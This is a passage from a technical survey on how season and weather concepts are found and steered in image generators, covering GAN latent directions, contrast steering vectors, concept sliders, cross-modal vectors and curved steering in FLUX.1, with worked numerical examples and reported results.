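where G is the generator, F the classifier, K = 1,000 and λ = 2. Suppose the "sunny" scores of three pictures change from 0.2 to 0.7, from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.4 to 0.3. The increases are 0.5 and 0.1, the decrease counts as zero, and Δs is 0.2. Ignoring decreases makes the measure lenient, because a direction that brightens half the pictures and darkens the rest can still score well.

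The fourth step, moving the code and looking at the new picture, is essential because it shows whether the generator can draw the attribute. In the bedroom model, even the least accurate boundary, the one for "railroad", classified 72.3% of cases correctly, although bedrooms do not contain railways. The classifier gives every picture some score for every attribute, so a probe can learn to predict these scores even if the generator cannot draw the attribute.

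"Sunny" scored high in all three outdoor models. "Boating" stood out for bridges, and "touring" for churches and towers. Yang and colleagues could also add clouds or vegetation to a bridge scene, and each change barely affected the other. This is good evidence that a GAN can learn a direction for weather without labels, but the outdoor attributes they discuss don't include snow or any season.

They also moved the code at some layers and not at others. Their StyleGAN has 14 layers, which they number from 0:

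| Layers | What they mainly controlled |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | layout of the room |
| 2–5 | objects, such as a bed or a sofa |
| 6–11 | attributes, such as lighting |
| 12–13 | colour scheme |

Twenty people judged which layers worked best for each change, and they chose layers 6 to 11 in 85% of their answers about attributes. The model in this test generated bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms, so the result does not directly show which layers control sunshine in an outdoor model. BigGAN, a GAN that takes a category label along with its random code, provides some wider support. When Yang and colleagues trained a version on a broad collection of scenes, attributes also responded best in the upper half of the network. If the seasons follow the same pattern, snow and winter light would depend mostly on the later layers, while coats, as objects, would depend on earlier ones.

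### Directions that people name afterwards

This method can find only attributes on its classifier's list. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) instead found directions first and then asked a person what each one changed. It used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on.

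For StyleGAN, they sampled a million random inputs, computed the vectors w and analysed these. A user edits a picture with

w′ = w + Vx

where the columns of V are the components and x holds the positions of sliders, one for each component. For BigGAN, which has no w, they analysed the activations of an early layer and worked back to the random code. In a StyleGAN2 model of faces, the first 100 of 512 components covered 85% of the variation.

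Principal component analysis ranks directions only by how much the activations vary along them, so the directions it finds need not mean anything to people. In the toy network with four pictures, the step from summer to winter was (1, 2) and the step from field to street was (2, −1). These steps have equal length and are at right angles, so the four activations vary equally in every direction. The method could therefore return the season, the place, or any mixture of the two as its first direction. If the step from field to street were twice as long, it would find the place first and the season second.

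Härkönen and colleagues reported a direction in BigGAN that changes the season of an image. A reviewer for the NeurIPS 2020 conference objected that it also changed the appearance of the object in the picture. The researchers suggested in reply that dogs photographed in snow may simply have heavier coats. If so, the generator had learned a real association, but using the direction to change the season would also change the dog.

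Other directions had similar side effects. Making a car sportier put it on an open road, and rotating a dog often opened its mouth. Restricting an edit to certain layers removed some of these associations, such as the one between head rotation and gender, but not all of them. Härkönen and colleagues traced several of the associations to the training photographs, such as marketing pictures of cars.

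A direction's name can also be wrong in another category. In BigGAN, zoom worked the same way in all the categories tested, but a direction that made pictures bluer could make them look like winter in one category and night in another. Someone who looked only at the first category might label the direction "winter", although the consistent effect was the colour change.

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, used a second network to decide which directions were worth keeping. Their program takes a random code, moves it by an amount ε along direction number k, and generates a picture before and after the move. The second network, the reconstructor, receives both pictures and must work out k and ε. Training adjusts the directions and the reconstructor together to reduce

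L = L_cl(k, k̂) + 0.25 · L_r(ε, ε̂)

where k̂ and ε̂ are the reconstructor's answers. The first term penalises choosing the wrong direction and the second penalises misjudging the distance. The generator itself stays unchanged. Directions with clearly different effects make the reconstructor's task easier, so training favours them.

The researchers learned 120 directions for BigGAN. Eleven assessors judged whether each direction had a consistent effect on a single, easily understood property. On average, they approved 69% of the learned directions, compared with 19% of random directions and 66% of the coordinate axes, which change one number of the code at a time. The learned directions were therefore only slightly better than the axes by this measure, but the reconstructor distinguished them with 85% accuracy, compared with 66% for the axes.

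Voynov and Babenko describe BigGAN directions for zoom, lighting, adding grass and removing the background, but none for snow or seasons. Yandex Research's company page *What deep generative models can do with images* lists summer turning into winter among the effects of moving a latent code, but as a general remark, not a measurement. The training objective may also make season directions harder to find, because a reconstructor can recognise a zoom in any picture more easily than a change that adds snow to a field and takes leaves off a street tree.

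People still had to choose and name the results. Voynov and Babenko report that one person needed about ten minutes to look through 128 directions. That is quick, but the list depends on what that person notices. *GANSpace* has the same limitation. *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* provides a clearer case of snow, since its labelled directions for BigGAN include one for "snow". Some of its directions also worked outside the category where the researchers had found them. One for "spooky", learned from cottages, also produced a spooky reflection on a lake.

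### A generator that knew the date but not the weather

In *Disentangling Random and Cyclic Effects in Time-Lapse Sequences*, Härkönen, Aittala and colleagues (2022) combined both approaches. They trained a separate StyleGAN2 for each of eight webcams, on 48,000 to 82,000 frames recorded over several years. Each generator received the time of day, time of year and long-term date as inputs. The frames had no weather labels, so the random latent code had to account for the weather.

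The network receives the time of year as two numbers, sin(2πt) and cos(2πt), where t is the time in years. If t = 0 is midwinter, the pair is (0, 1) in midwinter, (1, 0) in spring, (0, −1) in midsummer and (−1, 0) in autumn. These points lie on a circle, so December is next to January. Each layer uses weighted sums of the two numbers to set the strength of its visual features. Such a sum can peak at any date, so one feature can be strongest in January and another in July.

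Changing only the time-of-year input took the scene through the seasons, while a fixed latent code kept the weather roughly constant. For one mountain valley, the time of year, the time of day and the latent code each accounted for about 30% of the variation in the pictures. The researchers designed the circular season variable, so the result shows that a generator can use one but does not show that it would form one on its own.

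A control experiment reveals more about what a GAN learns by itself. When Härkönen and colleagues removed the daily and yearly inputs and kept only the long-term date, the time of year became part of the latent code. The generator still drew all the seasons, but users could control them only imprecisely. The experiment did not determine whether the code represented the season as a direction, a curve or a loop.

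The *GANSpace* method found that sunniness was the first component of the latent codes for every webcam. Clear, partly cloudy, overcast and foggy weather lay in that order along a straight line. In winter, there was also more snow under cloud and fog, and more melting under clear skies. Snow therefore depended on both the date and the weather, so using it to measure the season would have partly measured the weather too.

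The season input also captured an effect of the camera. One camera adjusted its brightness automatically, which darkened the sky in its winter pictures, and the generator learned the darker sky as part of winter. Nothing in the training data indicated that the camera was the cause.

### What carried over to later models

Text prompts have since replaced the 40 attribute values. Researchers who steer diffusion models still add a vector and compare the pictures before and after, but they usually add it to activations, since these models have no equivalent of w. Researchers also still search for unnamed directions in diffusion models. Schaerf's division of these models into layers for structure, content and surface resembles the order that Yang and colleagues found in StyleGAN.

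Success within one category is harder to repeat in a text-to-image model. The "sunny" direction in a bridge model had to work only on bridges, and each time-lapse generator produced a single view. A text-to-image model draws bridges, kitchens and beaches with the same network, so one winter direction may not work for all of them. If dogs in snow have thick coats in its training photographs, a diffusion model may also change the dog along with the season, as BigGAN did.

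## How is a named season found and changed in a current generator?

Yang and colleagues had to sort half a million random pictures with a classifier to find a direction for "sunny" in a GAN. A text-to-image model accepts the word "winter", so a researcher can prompt it for the same scene in two seasons and compare the model's internal values. The difference is a vector, and adding it to the values for a new scene should change that scene's season. Methods differ mainly in which internal values they compare and change.

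### The contrast recipe

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, use a standard version of this comparison for concepts such as age and cleanliness. Applied to summer and winter, it would work like this:

1. Make N pairs of inputs that differ only in season. Zeng and colleagues used 100 pairs per concept.
2. Run every input through the model and record the activation h at a chosen layer. An image has one activation per position, so take the average over all positions.
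3. Average the differences: v = (1/N) Σ (h_winter − h_summer).
4. Divide v by its length, which gives a vector v̂ of length 1.
5. While the model generates a new picture, replace h with h + αv̂ at the same layer. The number α is the strength, and a negative α steers towards summer.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and there are three pairs:

| Scene | Summer | Winter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
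| Field | (1, 2) | (5, 5) | (4, 3) |
| Street | (3, 0) | (6, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Lake | (2, 4) | (7, 5) | (5, 1) |

The average difference between the seasons is (4, 3). Its length is 5, so v̂ = (0.8, 0.6). If a new summer scene, a beach, has the activation (1, 1), a strength of α = 5 moves it by the full average difference, to (5, 4), and α = 2.5 moves it half as far, to (3, 2.5). In a real model researchers usually try a range of strengths, and Zeng and colleagues extended each range until the pictures began to break down.

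Averaging removes what is specific to one pair. The street's difference deviates from the average by (−1, 2) and the lake's by (1, −2), so these deviations cancel. Anything all the winter pictures share stays in the vector, so if they all have snow, the vector contains snow, even if the model represents snow and season separately.

The recipe returns a vector even when the steps from different pairs point in different directions. If half the steps point one way and half the opposite way, their average is close to zero, but dividing it by its length still produces a vector of length 1. Zeng and colleagues checked for this by splitting their pairs into random halves and computing the cosine between the two resulting vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Most cosines were at least 0.91, but some for vectors from images were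 only 0.45 to 0.84.

Text pairs are easy to write with a template such as "a street in summer" and "a street in winter". Image pairs that differ in only one property are hard to make. Zeng and colleagues generated a neutral picture, then used an editing model to change one property and keep everything else the same. They inspected all the pairs and had to redo fewer than 5%. They gave up on two other properties, including the switch from an onlooker's view to a participant's, because the model had to change the whole scene and seldom succeeded.

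A season lies between these cases. A convincing winter edit changes trees, ground, light and clothes together, but which of them change depends on the editing model. If the model always adds snow and never a coat, the vector will do the same. The webcam pictures that Laffont and colleagues collected avoid this problem because they show real seasonal changes, but they also differ in weather and passers-by.

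### Four places to make the change

Researchers have applied changes of this kind in at least four places:

| Place | Change |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck of a U-Net | h → h + Δh |
| Text embedding | e → e + μ(e_winter − e_summer) |
| Predicted noise | ε → ε + η(ε_winter − ε_summer) |
| Weights | W → W + αΔW |

Here h is the activation in the middle of the network, e is the encoded prompt, ε is the noise that the network predicts at one denoising step, and W is a matrix of the network's weights. The numbers μ, η and α set the strength.

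The U-Net's bottleneck is mostly of historical interest, since current transformer-based generators have none. *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 paper by Kwon, Jeong and Uh for the idea that the U-Net's middle layers form a semantic latent space, like the one in a GAN. The layer swaps by Schaerf and colleagues are evidence against this in Stable Diffusion 2.

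In Stable Diffusion XL, the middle of the network matters for layout. Wang, Stergiou and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-retained low-rank adapters for weather synthesis*, fed the outlines of an object into several blocks of the model. When they blanked the outlines at the middle block, objects disappeared or became badly distorted, while supplying outlines at that block alone restored most of the structure. They therefore used the middle block to preserve a photograph's layout while changing the weather with a prompt such as "realistic in snowy weather". In tests on 174 truck photographs, rain and snow came out more strongly without this protection but the scene changed more, a trade-off that also applies to season edits.

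Changing the text embedding takes the least computation, because the image network runs exactly as before. In *FreeSliders*, Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025) tested this in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to compare it with their own method, which changes the predicted noise. They kept the neutral embedding for the first 15 of 50 steps, so that the layout could form, and then switched to the changed one.

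Ezra and colleagues measured the results with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Their "range" is how much the scores for two opposite descriptions change from one end of the scale to the other. Over ten concepts, including age, glasses and cluttered rooms, changing the text embedding gave an average range of 0.93, compared with 2.85 for changing the predicted noise. They say the embedding gives weaker control because, once changed, it stays the same for all the remaining steps, whereas the predicted noise depends on how the picture looks at each step.

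### Concept algebra and what happened with food

Concept algebra, the method that goes with the theory of concept subspaces described earlier, also works on the network's prediction. To build a subspace for season, a researcher writes prompts that keep the scene fixed and vary only the season, such as "a field in spring" and "a field in autumn". The directions along which the predictions vary most span the subspace. The edit is then

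s_edit = (I − P) s[original prompt] + P s[new prompt]

where s[·] is the prediction for a prompt, P keeps only the part of a vector inside the season subspace, and I − P keeps the rest.

Suppose a prediction has three numbers and the season affects only the first two. "A street in summer" gives (2, 1, 7) and "a field in winter" gives (6, 4, 3). The edit takes the first two numbers from the winter field and the third from the street, which gives (6, 4, 7), a winter street. The method suits the four seasons because the subspace can have several dimensions, so spring need not lie on a line between winter and summer.

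The edit works only if winter affects the prediction for a field and for a street in the same way. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food*, tested this kind of assumption with regional cuisines in place of seasons and ingredients in place of scenes. They projected the predictions for many prompts into the cuisine subspace and computed a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points for the same cuisine lie close together and far from points for other cuisines.

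With prompts of the form "ingredient in region cuisine", the score was 0.33. Removing each ingredient's own average and spread raised it to 0.61, so the subspace meant to contain only the cuisine also contained information about the ingredient. With the same concepts phrased as "food in region cuisine made with ingredient", the score was 0.61 before the removal and 0.63 after, so the ingredient information had almost disappeared.

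Foods with strong regional ties did worse. In an experiment on turning bread into Japanese cuisine, the correction raised the score from −0.17 to 0.54. In one test of cooking methods such as steaming and baking, the score was 0.11 both before and after the correction. Zeng, Chen and Wong suspect that the subspace contained too little information about cooking.

The pictures show how such edits fail. When asked for an Asian version of a dish, the model often added chopsticks and small bowls of rice around the food. Boiled or poached food often looked the same while the objects around it changed. Bread in Japanese cuisine became sushi with a bread-like texture on top. The researchers suggest two possible causes. The prediction comes from the very end of the network, where texture may count for more than meaning. They also used only one prompt per region, which may have reduced Japanese cuisine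 to sushi.

Both causes could affect seasons. A winter subspace built from prompts about one snowy field might put a white texture on green leaves, or leave a tree in full leaf and add snow around it. Using prompts about many different places would reduce the second risk. The silhouette score can be used to compare wordings before generating any pictures. The food study discusses selected examples, so we can't estimate from it how common these failures are.

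### Is summer the negative of winter?

If summer were exactly the opposite of winter, a single vector would serve for both, with a plus sign for one and a minus sign for the other. Konate, Hamidi and colleagues, in *SphereEdit*, make a general claim of this kind about Stable Diffusion 1.5. At each denoising step they compute

v = ε(attribute) − ε(empty prompt)

and scale v to length 1. They then add it to the predicted noise, with attention maps to help keep the edit in the relevant region, such as the lips for lipstick. They report that "old" is approximately the negation of "young".

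The paper's evidence for this is a set of example pictures. They show a face with the vector for age, "female" or "Cyprus" added at strengths of +7.5 and −7.5. The positive age edit adds wrinkles and the negative one removes them. The paper's numerical tests cover other edits, such as adding glasses and a moustache, and do not measure whether the vectors for opposite concepts are negatives of each other. A direct test would compute one vector from the word "old" and another from "young", and check whether their cosine is close to −1.

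The negative of the winter vector probably often won't lead to summer. Each season's vector is its prediction minus the prediction for the empty prompt, so the winter and summer vectors point in exactly opposite directions only if the empty-prompt prediction lies on the straight line between the two season predictions. Suppose the prediction is (4, 0) for winter and (−1, 0) for summer. If it is (0, 0) for the empty prompt, the vectors are (4, 0) and (−1, 0), which are opposite. If it is (0, 2), they become (4, −2) and (−1, −2), which are at right angles, so the negative of the winter vector no longer leads to summer even though the season predictions are unchanged. Subtracting the summer prediction directly from the winter one gives (5, 0) in both cases, so a contrast between the two seasons is safer than a contrast between winter and an empty prompt.

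Gandikota and colleagues tested 15 concepts at 12 strengths each. Where the concept had a natural opposite, such as expensive and cheap, the CLIP score rose on one side and fell on the other by similar amounts. Where it had none, as with glasses, the negative side soon stopped having an effect, since a face without glasses has nothing left to remove. Summer and winter are like expensive and cheap if the researcher names both. A vector for "winter" alone might behave like the one for glasses, and its negative might remove the snow without adding leaves.

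Spring and autumn are harder because both would lie near the middle of a single axis from winter to summer, although one has blossom and the other has yellow leaves. SphereEdit can combine two vectors with the weights cos θ and sin θ. If winter is at 0° and spring at 90°, this formula puts the negative of winter at 180°, where summer should be, and the negative of spring at 270°, where autumn should be. The user has chosen this circular arrangement, and the model may not represent the seasons that way. Konate and colleagues tested no seasons, and they acknowledge that some attributes, such as ethnicity and disease, have no clear opposite. The contrast recipe does not depend on opposites, because a researcher can compute a separate vector for each pair of seasons.

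### Sliders for winter and for weather

A concept slider makes the change permanent by storing it in the weights. Gandikota and colleagues add a low-rank adapter to the network, ΔW = BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. For a weight matrix of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers, a full change would need a million numbers, while an adapter of rank 4 needs 8,000. For a winter slider, training would adjust the adapter until the changed network's prediction for a neutral prompt c matches

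ε(c) + η Σ_p [ε(winter, p) − ε(summer, p)]

where every ε on this line comes from the original network and p runs over properties that should stay the same. For their age slider, these were the names of races. With them, an edit of age also changed the person's race or gender in 10% of pictures, compared with 36% without them. For a season, the list could contain kinds of place. After training, the user sets α to any value, including a negative one, and no further training is necessary.

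Gandikota and colleagues made a winter slider for Stable Diffusion XL and report that it adds snow. They also made a "tropical" slider, which adds tropical plants, and a "delightful" slider, which sometimes brightens the weather and sometimes adds festive decorations. They published example pictures for these sliders but no scores, so it is unclear how often the winter slider works or whether it does anything besides add snow.

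The closest slider with a score is "sky". The table also includes LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. It has results for Prompt-to-Prompt too, an older editing method that adds a word to the prompt and reuses the original picture's attention maps.

| Concept | Rise in CLIP score, slider | Rise in CLIP score, Prompt-to-Prompt | LPIPS, slider | LPIPS, Prompt-to-Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
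| Age | 3.93 | 1.10 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Hair | 5.59 | 3.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Sky | 1.56 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Rusty | 7.60 | 7.67 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The sky slider had the smallest rise of the four and changed the picture the most. A low LPIPS value is considered good, on the assumption that an edit should leave most of the picture alone. That assumption makes sense for a beard but not for winter, which should change the ground, the trees and the light. A test of a season slider would have to separate these changes from unwanted ones, such as a building that moves.

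FreeSliders reaches the same target without an adapter, so trained weights are a convenient way to store the edit but are not essential to it. At each step after the layout has formed, it runs the original network on the neutral prompt and the two opposite prompts, then combines the predictions directly. This took 9.5 seconds per sample, compared with 6.5 for a trained slider, but saved 22 minutes of training per concept. Averaged over the ten image concepts, its range was 2.85 and its LPIPS was 0.018, compared with 2.54 and 0.062 for trained sliders.

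None of the ten image concepts is a season or a kind of weather. Two of the ten video concepts come close. One changes a mountain from dry and brown to snow-capped, and the other changes a tree from bare to leafy. Ezra and colleagues tested each with ten seeds in the video generator CogVideoX-2B, once with the same strengths for every concept and once with strengths that a program had tuned. The table gives the range for the appearance of single frames:

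| Method | Mountain, fixed strengths | Mountain, tuned | Tree, fixed strengths | Tree, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained slider | 2.46 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 3.01 |
| Text embedding | 2.46 | 1.91 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| FreeSliders | 1.59 | 1.33 | 1.05 | 2.34 |

The ranking of the methods changes from column to column, and the results vary widely between seeds. FreeSliders, for instance, scored 1.05 ± 1.02 for the tree at fixed strengths. The trained slider's score of 3.01 has a reported spread of zero over ten seeds, which looks like an error. The figures show that all three methods can put snow on a mountain, but are too noisy to show which would be best for a season.

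The tuning is needed because equal steps in strength do not change the picture by equal amounts. A face may hardly age between strengths 0 and 1 and then age by decades between 1 and 2. Similarly, setting winter to half strength may not make a picture half as wintry. This may be because the true path through the model's activations is curved. To even out the steps, the program finds the point where the concept stops increasing and spaces the steps so that each changes the picture by a similar amount. With tuning, a combined score for range, smoothness and preservation rose from 3.04 to 3.56 for FreeSliders and from 2.26 to 3.11 for trained sliders on images.

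### A winter vector taken from text

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a vector computed from text can steer image generation, and whether one computed from images can steer text generation. They used three models, each of which generates both text and images token by token with a single set of weights: UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). UniAR's image tokens come from a vision encoder aligned with language, while those of the other two come from tokenizers trained to reconstruct pixels.

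They studied eight concepts, which did not include season, each with two poles: emotion (sad or happy), age, cleanness, chaos (peaceful or chaotic), size, depth (far or near), position (left or right) and colour (blue or red). For each concept they computed one vector from 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a chef is sad" and "a chef is happy", and another from 100 pairs of images. They then added each vector at early, middle or late layers while the model generated text or images from 20 neutral prompts.

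The language model Gemini 3.7 Flash judged the results. It saw the steered and the unsteered output in random order and had to say which showed more of one pole, with a tie counting as a failure. Its agreement with a majority of three human reviewers was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For each vector, Zeng and colleagues combined the success rates at all strengths into one number between 0 and 1. They then calculated

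recovery = score of the vector from the other medium / score of the vector from the same medium

A recovery of 1 means that a vector from sentences steers images as well as a vector from images does.

| Concept | UniAR, text vector on images | UniAR, image vector on text | All models, text vector on images | All models, image vector on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
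| Age | 1.29 | 0.74 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Cleanness | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Chaos | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Size | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Depth | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Position | 0.07 | – | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Colour | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.68 |

In UniAR's middle layers, vectors from text recovered 84% of the effect on images, and vectors from images recovered 74% of the effect on text. The average for text leaves out position, because even the vector from text could hardly steer position in text. The figures for all models are averages over early, middle and late layers.

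Values above 1 need careful interpretation because they can reflect weak image vectors. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors often steered images better than image vectors did, mainly because the image vectors scored only 0.44 and 0.43 at the middle layers, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. The two kinds of vector were also tested over different ranges of strength. For steering images in UniAR, strengths went up to 10 for image vectors and 15 for text vectors, so equal recovery does not mean equal effect at the same strength.

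The method failed almost everywhere on left and right. Zeng and colleagues had expected position to be the hardest concept, since image generators often get spatial relations wrong. The method may also be partly to blame, because it averages an image's activations over all positions, which blurs the information about where an object is, and then adds the same vector at every position. A season depends less on location because it affects the whole scene, although snow still has to appear on the ground and not in the middle of a wall.

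In UniAR's middle layers, text and images occupy separate regions. The average activation for happy images was 53 times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. The step from sad to happy was still partly the same in text and images, with a cosine of 0.47 between the two vectors. The cosine was 0.60 for colour, 0.31 for age, 0.20 for cleanness and 0.14 for chaos, while random vectors stay within about 0.03 of zero. Similar directions helped with transfer to images but were not necessary, since depth and size transferred with recoveries of 0.85 and 0.73 despite cosines near zero.

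Cleanness and chaos are the best guides to what might happen with a season because, like winter, each takes one word in text but is spread over many objects in a picture. Both transferred well from text to images in UniAR. This suggests that a researcher could compute a winter vector from sentences such as "the street is in winter" and use it to steer pictures. The researcher would not need matching pairs of pictures or an editing model that might reduce winter to snow.

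The vector might still contain more than the sentences mention. Zeng and colleagues computed one vector from pairs of formal and colloquial English sentences, such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". Adding it to images produced suits, dress shoes and neatly stacked laundry. A vector from English to French sentences produced mansard roofs and vintage cars, and made people look more feminine. A winter vector could similarly add Christmas lights or fireplaces, because texts mention them together with winter. The prompt can limit such effects. Scenes that the prompt placed in East Asia stayed East Asian at every strength of the French vector.

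The result may also not extend to the most widely used generators. Models such as Qwen-Image-2.0 take their prompt from a separate language model, whose activations might not share directions with those of the image network. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wang and Li of BAGEL, a model with separate weights for text and images. In that study, vectors from text steered images, but vectors from images did not steer text well.

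All this has to be tested on seasons. A researcher could compute one winter vector from sentences and one from images in UniAR, then add each to the same new scenes, using the same seeds. The scenes should include places where winter brings no snow, such as a Mediterranean street, and the judge should assess leaves, light and clothing separately.

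## Is a season a straight direction or a curve?

A contrast vector leads from summer to winter, but going partway along it leads to autumn only if autumn lies on the straight line between them. In October 2026, Butt and colleagues tested this in the generator FLUX.1. Their concepts included the seasons, which is unusual for work on steering.

### An oak tree in five seasons

Their prompt was "an oak tree in an open field in spring, centered, wide shot", with "summer", "autumn", "late winter" or "deep winter" in place of "spring" for the other four pictures. Each set of five pictures shared a seed, so only the name of the season differed. They used 800 seeds to fit their models, 100 to check the fit and 600 to test steering. They treated age, hair, weather and other concepts in the same way, each with five ordered stages.

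FLUX.1 has 57 blocks, numbered from 0 to 56. In the first 19, the text vectors and the image patches have separate weights and exchange information through attention. In the other 38, they form a single sequence. A picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels has 4,096 patches, and each patch is a list of 3,072 numbers to which every block adds an update. The researchers measured the update from block 18, the last block with separate weights:

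x = (patch after block 18) − (patch before block 18)

This leaves out what earlier blocks had already stored in the patch. They fitted everything on FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of the model, with a single denoising step. They then tested steering in the same model with one and four steps, and in FLUX.1-dev, which takes 50 steps.

To see how the stages were arranged, they subtracted each seed's average over its five pictures, which removes much of what the noise contributed. They then plotted the rest along its main directions of variation. In every concept they plotted, the middle stages lay off the straight line between the first and the last.

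### What block 18 contributes

Butt and colleagues chose block 18 because its updates were large and removing them had a strong effect. When they set the block's update to zero for all 4,096 patches and let the later blocks run as usual, the pictures no longer showed the season in the prompt. The same happened with curly hair and facial expressions. The 38 later blocks still received the text vectors but did not restore the season.

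They then removed much smaller parts of the update. A few patches have updates 120 to 160 times as large as the median, and one of them, in the bottom left corner of the grid, appeared in every seed and concept they inspected. Removing that patch, the largest patch, or the largest 1% (about 41 patches) left the season intact. But these patches would have ruined the fit, because squaring the errors gives a patch 140 times the usual size almost 20,000 times the usual weight. If only 0.5% of patches were that large, they would account for about 99% of the total squared error. The researchers therefore left out the largest 1% before fitting.

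Very large values can affect the picture. In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) studied channels. A channel is the same position in every patch's list of numbers. In a table of a picture's activations, with a row for each patch and a column for each channel, Butt and colleagues removed rows and Turri and colleagues removed columns. Setting the channels with the largest average values to zero sharply reduced picture quality in FLUX.1 and several other models, while doing the same to an equal number of channels with small averages had little effect. Copying the large channels from one generation into another, with the same noise but a different prompt, moved the second picture towards the first prompt. Nobody has reported whether the season depends mainly on these channels.

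Removing block 18 shows that the season depends on this block, but not that the block is specific to seasons, because a block that affects almost everything in a picture would also affect the season. *Stable Flow* (Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues, 2024) bypassed each FLUX.1 block in turn on 64 varied prompts. Without block 18, the overall structure of the picture and the identity of its subject changed. *Stable Flow* classed it as one of ten vital blocks, which *DiFuse* (2026) lists as 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) also reports that the text vectors suddenly grow much larger at block 18, the last block with separate weights, which may mark a new stage of processing.

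*HierarchicalPrune* (2025), a study of how to make such models smaller, found that removing parts of the early blocks in FLUX.1-schnell badly damaged the pictures, but removing parts of the single-sequence blocks had little effect. This makes it less surprising that the later blocks did not restore the season. Steering is a more specific test than removal because it should change the season and leave the tree in place.

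### A curve with a single coordinate

Butt and colleagues model the update of one patch at stage k as

x_k ≈ b + γ(t_k)

Here b is what stays the same for that patch in all five pictures, such as the position of the trunk. The number t_k is the stage's place in the sequence, and γ maps it to a point on a curve. The formula resembles Modell's sum, which has one term for each concept, except that b contains everything other than the season.

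Suppose an activation has two numbers and γ(t) = (t, 4t − t²):

| Stage | t | γ(t) | Patch with b = (10, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0 | (0, 0) | (10, 5) |
| Summer | 1 | (1, 3) | (11, 8) |
| Autumn | 2 | (2, 4) | (12, 9) |
| Late winter | 3 | (3, 3) | (13, 8) |
| Deep winter | 4 | (4, 0) | (14, 5) |

The vector from spring to deep winter is (4, 0). Adding half of it to the spring patch gives (12, 5), which is 4 units away from autumn. The vector from spring to autumn on the curve is (2, 4). The step from spring to summer is (1, 3), but the step from autumn to late winter is (1, −1), so the right vector depends on the picture's current season.

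The researchers' method, KANSteer, learns two functions. An encoder e reads an activation and returns its coordinate z, and a decoder γ returns the point on the curve for that coordinate. Both are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which are built from learned functions of one number each. The decoder has 3,072 such functions, one for every number in a patch. Training reduces

L = Σ ‖[γ(z_j) − γ(z_i)] − (x_j − x_i)‖² + λ Σ max(0, z_i − z_j)

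where z_i = e(x_i) and the sums run over all pairs of stages with i before j. Five stages give ten pairs. The first term compares the step along the curve with the change in the activation, so b cancels. The second adds a penalty whenever an earlier stage has a higher coordinate than a later one, and λ sets its weight. The researchers therefore supply the order of the stages, and finding the same order in the fitted curve is no evidence that the generator had it already.

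To steer a picture by an amount α, the program finds the current coordinate and adds the corresponding step:

x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, then c cancels and the step is αw for every x. Adding a fixed vector is therefore the special case of a straight curve. In the experiments, the program adds the step at block 18 and every later block, rescaling it to the usual size of the activations at each block.

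*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports similar advantages for curves in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the model simple questions about ages, letters, weekdays and months. They drew a smooth curve through the average activation for each answer, then moved an activation either along the curve or straight from one average to another. The model's most probable answer passed through neighbouring values in order along the curve, but often jumped between values that were not neighbours on the straight path. For ages, distances along the curve correlated at 0.999 with differences in the model's answers, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances.

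A curve does not always help. *Curveball Steering* (2026), another study of language models, found that different regions of activation space needed different steering vectors. But for one of its concepts, willingness to accept correction, a fixed vector worked better.

### Average results over ten concepts

For each stage, Butt and colleagues chose the steering strength that made the pictures best match the stage's prompt, as scored by SigLIP2, a model that compares pictures with text. They chose the strengths before the test, using separate pictures, and required the strengths to follow the order of the stages. This let the line and the curve each use a suitable strength for autumn.

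The main measure, directional CLIP, comes from a method for training GANs. Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021), in *StyleGAN-NADA*, wanted to turn a generator of dogs into one of cats using only the two words. When they rewarded it for matching the word "cat", it could improve its score with tiny pixel changes that fooled CLIP, or by drawing the same picture every time. They therefore compared changes:

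directional CLIP = cos(picture after − picture before, new text − old text)

Each term is the vector CLIP computes from a picture or a text, so the value is high if the picture changed in the same direction as the text. For a season, the text might change from spring to deep winter while the picture changes from the unsteered tree to the steered one.

These are the averages for FLUX.1-schnell in one step:

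| Measure | Better if | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional CLIP | higher | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| Similarity to a directly prompted picture | higher | 0.856 | 0.902 |
| Match with the prompt | higher | 0.537 | 0.559 |
| Change from the unsteered picture (LPIPS) | lower | 0.243 | 0.228 |
| Fréchet inception distance (FID) | lower | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| Unexplained share of activation changes | lower | 0.619 | 0.467 |

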